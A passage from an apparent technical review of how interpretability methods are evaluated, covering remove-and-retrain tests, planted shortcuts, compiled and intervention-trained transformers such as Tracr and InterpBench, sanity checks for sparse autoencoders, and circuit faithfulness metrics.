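
The conditional scores do better on ROAR, although the model ignores x2. The interventional scores describe the model correctly but do worse, because x2 stays in the data two times out of three and the retrained model can use it instead. ROAR therefore favours explanations that are true to the data, even if the researcher has not chosen a side in the dispute about value functions.

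Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, but that if it doesn't change, those pixels may have been useless or other pixels may have carried the same information.

Madsen and colleagues address redundancy with Recursive ROAR, which removes a tenth of the words, retrains the model, calculates new attribution scores for the retrained model, and repeats. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great". After that word is removed, the retrained model has to use "liked", and a faithful method will then rank "liked" highly enough that it is removed too. In the four-feature example, removing one feature at a time this way removes x1 and then x2, so the interventional scores also reach 50%.

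To summarise the results in one number, they use

faithfulness = (area between the random control's curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random control's curve and the accuracy with every word masked)

The curves show accuracy as more words disappear. The score is 0 for a method that is no better than random, and negative for one that is worse. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the results depended heavily on the model:

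| Method | Recurrent network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5% | not tested |
| Gradient | 18.7% | 50.7% |
| Gradient times input | −10.7% | 41.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | −13.9% | 56.7% |

IG ranked last with the recurrent network and first with RoBERTa, a transformer. Across eight datasets, no method was consistently best. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers need to retest methods for each task and model. They also say that Recursive ROAR evaluates a kind of model on a task, not one particular trained network. Recalculating the scores moves the evaluation further from the original network, because after the first step the scores explain the retrained networks that replace it. Labels can also still leak, as in one reasoning task where RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly when 60% of the words were missing.

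Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the network's final layer. The retrained network stays closer to the original model because its earlier layers still process the image as before, and the test runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. On ImageNet, IG did well on a ResNet-50 but was almost indistinguishable from random on a transformer. The test is more credible because it can produce poor results for the method its designers favour.

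### Moving the input instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAR either deletes a pixel completely or leaves it alone. Suppose two classes differ in two pixels, and either pixel is enough to tell them apart. Attributions of (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) then do equally well under ROAR, because accuracy falls only after both pixels are removed. Rotating the coordinates can also change the result, since one feature in the new coordinates may combine several pixels.

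GOAR subtracts the whole attribution vector from the image, so high-scoring pixels change more than low-scoring ones. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images into realistic ones, then cleans up the result, because the retrained classifier could otherwise learn to recognise traces of the subtraction. The researcher retrains the classifier and counts how many images it has misclassified at any strength of subtraction.

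Park and colleagues tested GOAR on tabular data, taking the correct answers from interpretable models such as logistic regression. On census data, GOAR's results had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each method's top features overlapped with the correct ones, while ROAR's had a correlation of −0.75. But GOAR favours gradients, because subtracting scores from an input treats them as a direction in which to move it. That makes sense for a gradient, but we can't subtract a Shapley value of 7 logits from an applicant's salary. The gradient and SmoothGrad came out best on all the datasets, and if the correct answers are a linear model's coefficients, they favour gradients too. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

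### Better scores from less informative maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an attribution can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. In their example, two features are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. The attribution scores are (2, 1) if the model relies on the first feature and (1, 2) if it relies on the second, and each case is equally likely. They then process the scores by a fixed rule, which replaces both with their sum and subtracts a small amount, say 0.1, from the second. The result is always (3, 2.9). Removing the top feature gives:

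| Model relies on | Original scores | Accuracy after removal | Processed scores | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | (2, 1) | 50% | (3, 2.9) | 50% |
| Second feature | (1, 2) | 100% | (3, 2.9) | 50% |

The original scores identify exactly which feature the model relies on, and accuracy after retraining averages 75%. The processed scores are the same for both models, so they give no information about either, but using them always removes the feature that determines the label. Accuracy after retraining is then 50%, which is a better result under ROAR. The example is artificial, because a model that relied on the second feature would be right only half the time and nobody would keep it. It proves that the problem can occur but doesn't show that it is common.

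Something similar happened with real photographs. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Song, Cha and Seo removed half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the model. After retraining, accuracy was 70.99% with scattered pixels and 28.15% with rectangles, so the random rectangles get a far better ROAR score. Accuracy was higher with scattered pixels because a network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, which it can't do for a whole missing part such as the bird's head.

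If maps that highlight solid patches score better on ROAR, blurring an attribution map should improve its score, because blurring spreads high attribution values to neighbouring pixels. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, whose method of filling in removed pixels doesn't change which pixels are removed. Without blurring, the smoothness of the maps still accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

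Some of the individual gains were small, and a count of wins doesn't show their size. A more favourable interpretation is that blurring can make a noisy map more accurate, even though it can't add information about the model. Averaging ten thermometer readings similarly discards information but usually gives a result closer to the true temperature. Noise reduction can't explain the success of random rectangles, however, since they had no signal to clean up.

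Shape also helps explain the 2018 results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels all over the image. Removing a solid patch destroys a lot of information, so these two methods excel when ROAR removes their top pixels. Keeping a solid patch preserves less information than keeping the same number of scattered pixels, so their advantage disappears in keep-and-retrain. The reverse applies to the basic methods. Much of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead over the random control may therefore come from comparing patches with scattered pixels. This doesn't show that it is a bad method, because objects probably do matter to the classifier.

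### Comparisons that ROAR can support

Researchers still rely on these tests. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for the strangeness of altered inputs, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses ROAD results on three classifiers as evidence for its new method. Such results would be more convincing alongside a measure of how smooth each method's maps are, as Song, Cha and Seo recommend. A random control with the same smoothness would be better still. Swapping a method's maps between images is one way to create this control, because it keeps the maps' shapes but breaks their connection to the images. If the real maps don't score better than the swapped ones, the score isn't evidence that the method has found what matters in each image.

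ROAR removes the features that a ranking places highest from a dataset, then trains a new model of the same type to measure how much information about the label was lost. It can support a claim that one ranking removes more information than another if the dataset, the replacement value and the share of features removed are the same, and both rankings treat signs the same way. It is weak evidence that a method explains a particular model incorrectly, because redundant features, the treatment of signs and scattered pixels can each make a correct explanation score worse than a random ranking.

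Retraining is appropriate when people want to know about the information in the data. Suppose a hospital wants to stop collecting half of its 40 routine measurements. It will have to train a new model anyway, and redundancy shows which measurements it can do without. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) runs ROAR in a way that suits this case, on tables of census and credit-card data. For each method, it averages the scores into a single ranking and removes the same columns for everyone. The pattern of missing columns then can't reveal anyone's label, and tables have no solid patches for the test to reward. If the hospital instead wants to know why its current model flagged a patient, a new model's accuracy can't show which explanation is right.

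## Models whose mechanism is known in advance

Nobody can check which explanation of the hospital's current model is right, because nobody knows how that model works. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding what a model should rely on, constructing or training it accordingly, and scoring each method by how much of the known mechanism it finds. As in the removal tests, a method only has to rank the words or components.

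### Planted shortcuts in text and images

Classifiers often learn shortcuts, rules that fit the training data but not the task. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, mention sentiment models that look for phrases like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review, and an image model that recognised horses by a watermark. To test attribution methods, they plant shortcuts of their own:

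1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a made-up token that decides the label.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and let the shortcut set the label. Add these copies to the training data, which grows by 20%. Make a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly everything right on the test set and that the second does no better than chance.
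5. Rank the tokens of each test example with every attribution method.
6. Calculate precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, looking only at as many top tokens as the shortcut contains.

They used three types of shortcut. In the simplest, one token gives the label. In the second, that token counts only if a particular context token is also present. In the third, two tokens appear and their order gives the label. These are the precision scores for the first two types on SST-2, the film-review sentences:

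| Method | Recurrent network: one token | Recurrent network: with context | BERT: one token | BERT: with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| IG, special-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

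The gradient methods here explain the logit. The special token stands for an unknown word in the recurrent network and for a masked word in BERT, which is a transformer. A random ranking of the tokens in a 20-token sentence would score about 0.05 with one planted token and 0.09 with two.

The best method depends on the network. Gradient times input finds every single-token shortcut in the recurrent network but fewer than a third of them in BERT, where the length of the plain gradient is almost perfect. A method that succeeds on an easy shortcut may also fail on a harder one. On longer film reviews, the score of gradient times input in the recurrent network fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a context token.

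The rule for combining a word's numbers into one score matters as much as the choice of method. On BERT, scoring each word by the length of its gradient instead of the mean of the gradient's entries raised precision from 0.41 to 0.99. Bastings and colleagues think averaging gradients is why another team found planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time. Switching from logits to probabilities made little difference except for IG. With two classes, the slope of the probability is the slope of the logit times p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every word in a sentence, so it doesn't change the ranking. IG averages slopes over many points, and the factor changes from point to point, so its ranking can change.

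The check in step 4 is convincing for single tokens but weaker for tokens that need a context. Every test example contains the context token, so a model could ignore it and still classify them all correctly. The training data discourage this, because some examples contain only one of the two tokens and keep their original labels. LIME's precision of 0.84 also suggests that the recurrent network usually responds to both tokens. But if a method misses the context token in a particular case, the accuracy check can't show whether the method failed to identify it or the model didn't use it.

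Researchers have planted shortcuts in images too. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) report in *Tracr* that two earlier teams made the backgrounds of photographs correlate with the label, and that a third got a similar result by reassigning labels. Lindner and colleagues object that this reveals only part of the model, because we know that it uses the background but not which components process the background or what else the model uses.

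### A program compiled into weights

Lindner and colleagues therefore specify the whole network. Their software, Tracr, takes a program written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and calculates weights that carry out the program. No training takes place. One of their programs finds, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

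previous = all positions up to and including this one

fraction = average of is_x over previous

RASP operations that treat each token separately become multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), and operations that select and average over positions become attention heads. Tracr also reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. In this model, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and the fraction. For the text "x a c x", the network writes these values:

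| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP writes is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer writes the fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The attention head carries out the last two lines of the program. Tracr sets the head's weights so that each selected position gets a raw score of 100 and other positions in the text get 0. The softmax turns these scores into almost exactly equal weights on the selected positions. At "c", the head puts a third of its attention on each of "x", "a" and "c", so it outputs the average of their values (1, 0 and 0), which is 1/3.

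The network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end, because its layers come in pairs, but neither does anything. A circuit method should therefore return only the first MLP and the second attention layer.

Compiled models may be too easy a test, though. Most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own axis, so a researcher could read the algorithm directly from the activations. Lindner and colleagues advise treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also warn that some methods might depend on properties that only trained models have.

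Compressing the residual stream was meant to make the models more realistic. The fraction program worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. The compressed model of a program that sorts numbers was nearly perfectly accurate, but it used a somewhat different computation. The outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original model used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. The program no longer described the model exactly, so it could no longer serve as an exact answer key.

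### Training with interchange interventions

Researchers can also train an ordinary network until its components behave like the variables of a program. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this method as interchange intervention training. The researcher assigns each variable to a component, for example is_x to the first MLP. An interchange intervention is activation patching, used here for training instead of analysis. The researcher runs the model on one input, the base, but replaces the component's activation with the one it has on another input, the source.

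Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x c a". On the source, is_x is 0, 1, 0, 0. Putting these values into the program while it runs on the base changes the fractions to 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Training pushes the network to give the same fractions when its first MLP takes its value from the source:

interchange loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of error[P(b, with V from s), N(b, with C from s)]

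According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method in diabetes research, a loss of zero guarantees that the program is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that swapping a variable in the program always has the same result as swapping the network component assigned to it.

This guarantee does not cover components that have no matching variable. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that returns 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the planted circuit. Suppose the components compute A = 3x, B = x and C = −x, the network returns A + B + C + 2, and the researcher has matched A to the program's variable 3x. With a base of 1 and a source of 2, swapping A gives 6 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 8, as in the program. The same holds for every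 pair of inputs, so the interchange loss is zero. But swapping B gives 3 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 6, when the right answer for the base is 5. B and C both affect the output, but their effects cancel when neither is swapped.

Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss:

strictness loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of error[correct output for b, N(b, with U from s)]

U is a component with no matching variable. In the example, this loss penalises the network for returning 6 instead of 5. A third loss, the behaviour loss, penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes. Gupta and colleagues call the full procedure strict interchange intervention training. It still allows the extra components to add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant leaves the output the same.

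### InterpBench and five circuit methods

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. 85 of them follow RASP programs, and one follows a simplified circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They evaluated 16 of the models based on programs. Without the strictness loss, components outside the planted circuits often affected the output, but with it, swapping any one of these components rarely did.

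InterpBench checked the realism of its models by comparing them with compiled models and with "natural" ones, trained on the same tasks without interventions. For the fraction program, it compared the spread of weights in one layer, using a measure of divergence that is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 between the natural and compiled models and 0.16 between the natural and InterpBench models. The paper also ran ACDC on all three types of model, ablated the components that ACDC rejected, and recorded accuracy at various thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the results for natural models had a correlation of 0.80 with those for InterpBench models and 0.57 with those for compiled models.

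These checks show that the models resemble other small networks trained on the same tasks, which is very different from resembling a language model. The second check also measures realism by how the models respond to ACDC, one of the methods the benchmark evaluates.

Gupta and colleagues scored five methods by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection from outside it. Random rankings average 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time by patching, did best overall:

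| Method compared with ACDC | How it works | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | estimates all patching effects at once from gradients | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | learns which components to keep | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | learns which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | averages the gradients over several points | 0.10 | 0.56 |

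The last column compares ACDC's score on a random task with the other method's score on a random task, so 0.5 would mean neither method has an advantage.

The benchmark clearly separated ACDC from EAP and from the component version of subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, could not separate ACDC from subnetwork probing. ACDC's lead over the connection version of subnetwork probing is much less certain, because a chance of 0.54 is barely an advantage and a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when researchers make several comparisons. Gupta and colleagues write that EAP-IG is "as good as ACDC" because the difference was not significant, but 16 tasks are too few to show that two methods are equally good.

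### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Each InterpBench model performs only one task. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, instead planted algorithms in GPT-2-large, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They compiled three programs into models, for checking brackets, counting the letter "x" and adding whole numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-large on each task so that a linear map could recover the compiled model's variables from GPT-2-large's residual stream. Accuracy on the three tasks reached 99.9%, 99.2% and 95.0%, and the model predicted unrelated text about as well as before. Adding noise to the planted subspace harmed performance much more than adding it in random directions, so the model was using the planted variables.

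The model did not always use the planted variables outside the training data. On inputs three times as long, the bracket checker was still 98.5% accurate, but the counter was only 2.8% accurate. Accuracy on four-digit sums was 0.9%. The compiled programs could not handle some of the new inputs, so not every failure is evidence that the planting failed. Vergara-Browne and Soto still conclude that the model probably stops representing the same variables when inputs are very different from the training examples. If so, a researcher who tested a circuit method on such inputs would be checking its results against a mechanism the model was not using.

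Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a neural network to recognise circuits from examples, which required more models with known circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, they tried to train models to implement 30 new programs, using strict interchange intervention training. One program didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, so they kept the remaining eight. Because so many failed, these eight may over-represent mechanisms that are easy to plant.

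They also found that many of InterpBench's 86 models share the same circuits. They dropped 48 models whose circuits, at the level of detail the benchmark evaluates, were identical to those of eight others. Many of the programs apply a single function, such as squaring or doubling, to every number in a list, and probably need the same connections. Counting identical circuits as separate tests would exaggerate the evidence for one method over another.

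On 16 models that they had set aside for testing, Tan and colleagues reran the five methods from InterpBench. The table shows the median AUROC across all thresholds and the average gap between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's:

| Method | AUROC (higher is better) | Gap in behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.168 |
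| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.138 |

EAP finds the planted connections better than either form of subnetwork probing but is worst at preserving behaviour. Tan and colleagues point out that a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the planted connections, so researchers who know the mechanism still have to choose a score. The ranking also depends on how AUROC is calculated. When Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes instead of all thresholds, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell behind two of their new methods.

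EAP also ranks differently than it did in 2024, when it did worse than both forms of subnetwork probing. The two evaluations used different sets of models, and in their main evaluation Tan and colleagues used separate models to choose between signed and absolute scores for each method. It is unclear which of these changes helped EAP.

A method can also have a high AUROC while making many mistakes, because the planted circuit contains only 5.7% of the connections in the median test model. The method can rank most of the other connections correctly and still return a poor circuit. When Tan and colleagues limited each circuit to the size of the planted one, ACDC found a median of 56% of the planted connections, and 71% of the connections it returned were in the planted circuit.

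### Models that have learned nothing

Researchers can also use a model with random weights, which is known to have learned nothing. An explanation of it should therefore not look like evidence of learning. The heatmap check that guided backpropagation failed was an early version of this idea. Passing that check proves little, because a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a method that printed the network's first hundred weights would give a completely different result once the weights were random.

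Recent studies apply the same idea to SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models with randomised weights. In several settings, the SAEs got similar overall interpretability scores whether or not the language model had been trained. One possible reason is that a random network still responds differently to different words. An SAE can find a feature that is active only on the word "chemistry", and a person can label it easily, even though the network contains no learned information about chemistry.

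Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Their random controls fix either the directions of the features or the pattern of when they are active. These controls scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
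| Predicting properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A fully trained SAE scores 0.90 for interpretability, but a partly random one scores 0.87. This doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, because the random controls still learn whatever the researchers didn't fix. Trained features could also be better in ways that these tests don't measure. But showing that an SAE has found the model's own features requires a test that the random controls fail.

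Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from a known set of features, so they could check the features an SAE found directly against the true ones. Three of the four types of SAE they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Recovery can be much better under other conditions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial experiment in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of 128 true features when they kept 20 features active at a time, but only 23.4% when they kept 50 active.

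### What counts as the right answer

All these tests assume that researchers can say what the right answer is. This is harder than it sounds, even for a model that only subtracts one number from another. Suppose a model estimates how much honey is in a jar. Its inputs are x1, the weight of the full jar, and x2, the weight of the same jar when empty:

x1 = signal + noise, x2 = noise, f = x1 − x2

The signal is the amount of honey and the noise is the weight of the jar. We measure both as differences from their averages, in units of 100 grams, and let each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The model is always right, which would be impossible without x2. But x2 alone can't help predict the amount of honey, because heavy jars contain no more honey on average than light ones. Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor.

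Here are the scores for two jars with the same amount of honey, using the average jar as the baseline for IG:

| Score for x1, x2 | Heavy jar: inputs (2, 1) | Light jar: inputs (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| IG and interventional Shapley values | 2, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For the light jar, IG gives all the credit to x2. The full jar has an average weight, so only the low weight of the empty jar shows that there is extra honey. Conditional Shapley values give x2 half the credit for the light jar. They give it none for the heavy jar, because a full weight of 2 is possible only with a lot of honey.

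*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes popular methods for assigning importance to suppressors. It argues that such methods can't distinguish features associated with the outcome from features that aren't. They may also suggest changes that have no effect in the real world, such as moving the honey to a lighter jar to get more of it. These are good objections if the user wants to learn about honey. But an explanation used to debug the model should include x2, because a faulty scale for empty jars would make every estimate wrong.

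So the answer key can reasonably contain both x1 and x2, if "important" means that the model uses a feature, or only x1, if it means that the feature is associated with the label. A researcher has to choose between these definitions before planting anything, and the choice can determine which method scores best. Bastings and colleagues' keys follow the first definition. In a balanced dataset, their context token is not associated with the label on its own, and a method that left it out for this reason would lose half its precision.

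Even when we know every weight and exactly which components produce the output, whether an input token mattered still depends on the baseline, meaning the token that replaces it. In the fraction program, the output at "c" in the text "x a c x" is 1/3. Replacing "a" with "x" raises it to 2/3, but replacing "a" with "b" changes nothing.

### Unplanned computation and biased tests

The definition is less of a problem for circuits, because the researcher can list the components that carry out the program. But the trained network may also use others. Gupta and colleagues tested this by replacing everything outside each planted circuit with its average activation. The classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The fraction program's model fell to 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original output to count as correct. Its accuracy was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25,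 but that is very generous for a fraction between 0 and 1.

Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many activations at once puts a network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and that realistic models would have similar problems. This is true but may not fully explain the drop. If the outside components only added constants, replacing them with their averages should change nothing. The drop suggests that some of them vary with the input and matter in combination. The strictness loss would not detect this, because it swapped only one outside component at a time. For 69 newer models, the researchers swapped a random set of outside components together, half of them on average, which should allow less unplanned computation.

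Training by intervention may also favour methods that intervene. ACDC ranks connections by the effect of patching them, and strict training makes patches outside the planted circuit harmless. ACDC therefore tests for almost exactly the property that the training created. Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in their models, possibly because of this training, and suggest that these could explain the poor results of EAP and subnetwork probing.

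The evidence for such a bias is mixed. EAP-IG also uses gradients, and it came close to ACDC in both evaluations. On a task about whether words have an odd or even number of letters, ACDC did worse than every method except EAP. The bias is therefore too weak to decide every comparison, but it could still explain part of ACDC's lead over EAP.

The models' small size is another limitation. The largest in Tan and colleagues' test set has 1,520 connections, while GPT-2 small has about 32,500. Gupta and colleagues respond that if a method fails on small, simple models, it will not give faithful results on large ones. But their finding about gradients weakens this argument, because a method could fail on InterpBench for a reason that does not apply to ordinary language models.

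Circuits that people have found by hand in larger models are not clearly better answer keys. Gupta and colleagues examined the best-known one, the circuit GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found that some components outside it had larger effects on the output than some components inside it. Bastings and colleagues plant shortcuts in the training data, which avoids both the hand-made key and the training by intervention. But planting a shortcut doesn't determine how the network processes it, so this method can't provide a key for circuits.

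## Scores based on causal interventions

Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit is enough for a task without knowing the correct circuit in advance. They keep the circuit's components running, replace the activations of everything else, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. The test works on sets of heads, connections or neurons, so researchers can score circuits from different methods on the same scale.

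### The share of behaviour that a circuit recovers

Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures the output, in their case by the logit difference between two answers. The intact model gives m(N), the model with everything outside the circuit ablated gives m(C), and the model with everything ablated, called the empty circuit, gives m(∅). A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit and 1 if it matches the intact model.

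Suppose a model's logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than its logit for "John". The replacement activations come from a sentence with the names swapped, on which the logit for "John" is 4 higher. The empty circuit then has a logit difference of −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 recovers 6 of the 8 logits between −4 and 4, so its faithfulness is 0.75.

Two scores based on causal interventions measure the same quantity, so we can subtract one from the other even if one circuit came from gradients and the other from a learned mask. This holds only if both scores use the same counterfactual input to supply the replacement activations, the same kind of ablation, the same output measure, and circuits of the same size.

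### What the set-up decides

The counterfactual input partly defines the task. If the counterfactual sentence swaps the two names, the circuit has to distinguish Mary from John. If it replaces one name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one. Information the two sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, survives the ablation even if the circuit lacks the components that compute it. The output measure can also miss errors. A circuit that puts "Mary" 4 logits above "John" gets a perfect score even if it ranks "the" above both.

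In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, an early study of these choices, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six decisions behind any ablation test, including whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. The seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different combinations.

They then retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The original study reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. (That figure is m(C)/m(N), which leaves out the empty circuit and would give 50% instead of 75% in the example above.) The score moved with every detail they tried:

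| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections instead of whole components | higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specified ones | lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Cutting connections at specified positions most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claim about the circuit, and the median score for that version was well over 100%.

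The choice in the last row of the table, whether to average before or after calculating percentages, can matter more than the rest. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Calculating percentages first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score yet match the model on few individual prompts.

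They also used the compiled model that calculates the fraction of tokens that are "x". Its attention head has a connection from the input that it uses only to get the position of each token. Positions are the same in every text, so patching the connection with its value from another text changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation includes the connection in the circuit, because setting it to zero destroys the information about position.

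An earlier comparison graded circuit-finding methods that use patching against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and none of them recovered the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct under patching, and adapted two of the three methods to rank connections. All three then found the circuit perfectly. Even though every weight was known, the correct circuit depended on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

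### Circuit size and two ways to summarise faithfulness

Larger circuits usually recover more of a model's behaviour, so a fair comparison has to take size into account. Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

size of C = Σ over connections (u, v) in C of (neurons of u in C) / (all neurons of u)

Including a whole component in a circuit counts as including all its outgoing connections. If a component has 100 outgoing connections, including all of it adds 100 to the total, including ten of its connections adds 10, and including a quarter of its neurons (the dimensions of its output) adds 25. Dividing the total by the number of connections in the network gives the circuit's size as a share of the network.

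Counting connections makes sizes comparable by convention. In GPT-2 small's usual graph, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing connections and a head in the last layer has two, so the first counts about 200 times as much as the second. Someone who regards each head as one thing to understand would count them equally. Counting connections also puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage, which Mueller and colleagues give as the likely reason those methods performed poorly.

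To avoid judging a method by one circuit, the benchmark asks for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. It then summarises the faithfulness of the whole series in two ways:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the method's circuit containing a fraction k of the connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

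CPR and CMD can favour different circuits. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and an empty circuit has a logit difference of 0. At a given circuit size, one method finds a circuit with a logit difference of 5 and another finds one with 3.6, so their faithfulness is 1.25 and 0.9. The first circuit adds more to CPR, but the second does better on CMD because its faithfulness is only 0.1 from the full model's, compared with 0.25 for the first. A circuit can exceed the full model by leaving out components that push towards the wrong answer. CPR is therefore better suited to finding the components that help the model succeed, while CMD is better suited to finding a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, including the components that hurt its performance.

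Large circuits dominate both scores, because sizes from 20% to 100% make up four-fifths of the area. A method whose circuits recover none of the behaviour at 10% of the connections and all of it from 20% upwards would have a CMD of 0.15. That is much better than the 0.75 that random circuits score on GPT-2, but the method would not help someone trying to explain the behaviour with 1% of the network. The faithfulness curve is more informative than the area for that purpose.

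### How circuit methods compare

These are some of Mueller and colleagues' results for the sentences about two names. The first column gives AUROC for a small model with a planted circuit, trained the same way as InterpBench's models. AUROC is the chance that a planted connection ranks above one that was not planted.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: CMD (lower is better) |
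|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Uniform gradient sampling learns which connections to keep. The information flow routes method measures how similar the vectors at the two ends of a connection are, without intervening. EAP-IG did best on average across all the tasks and models.

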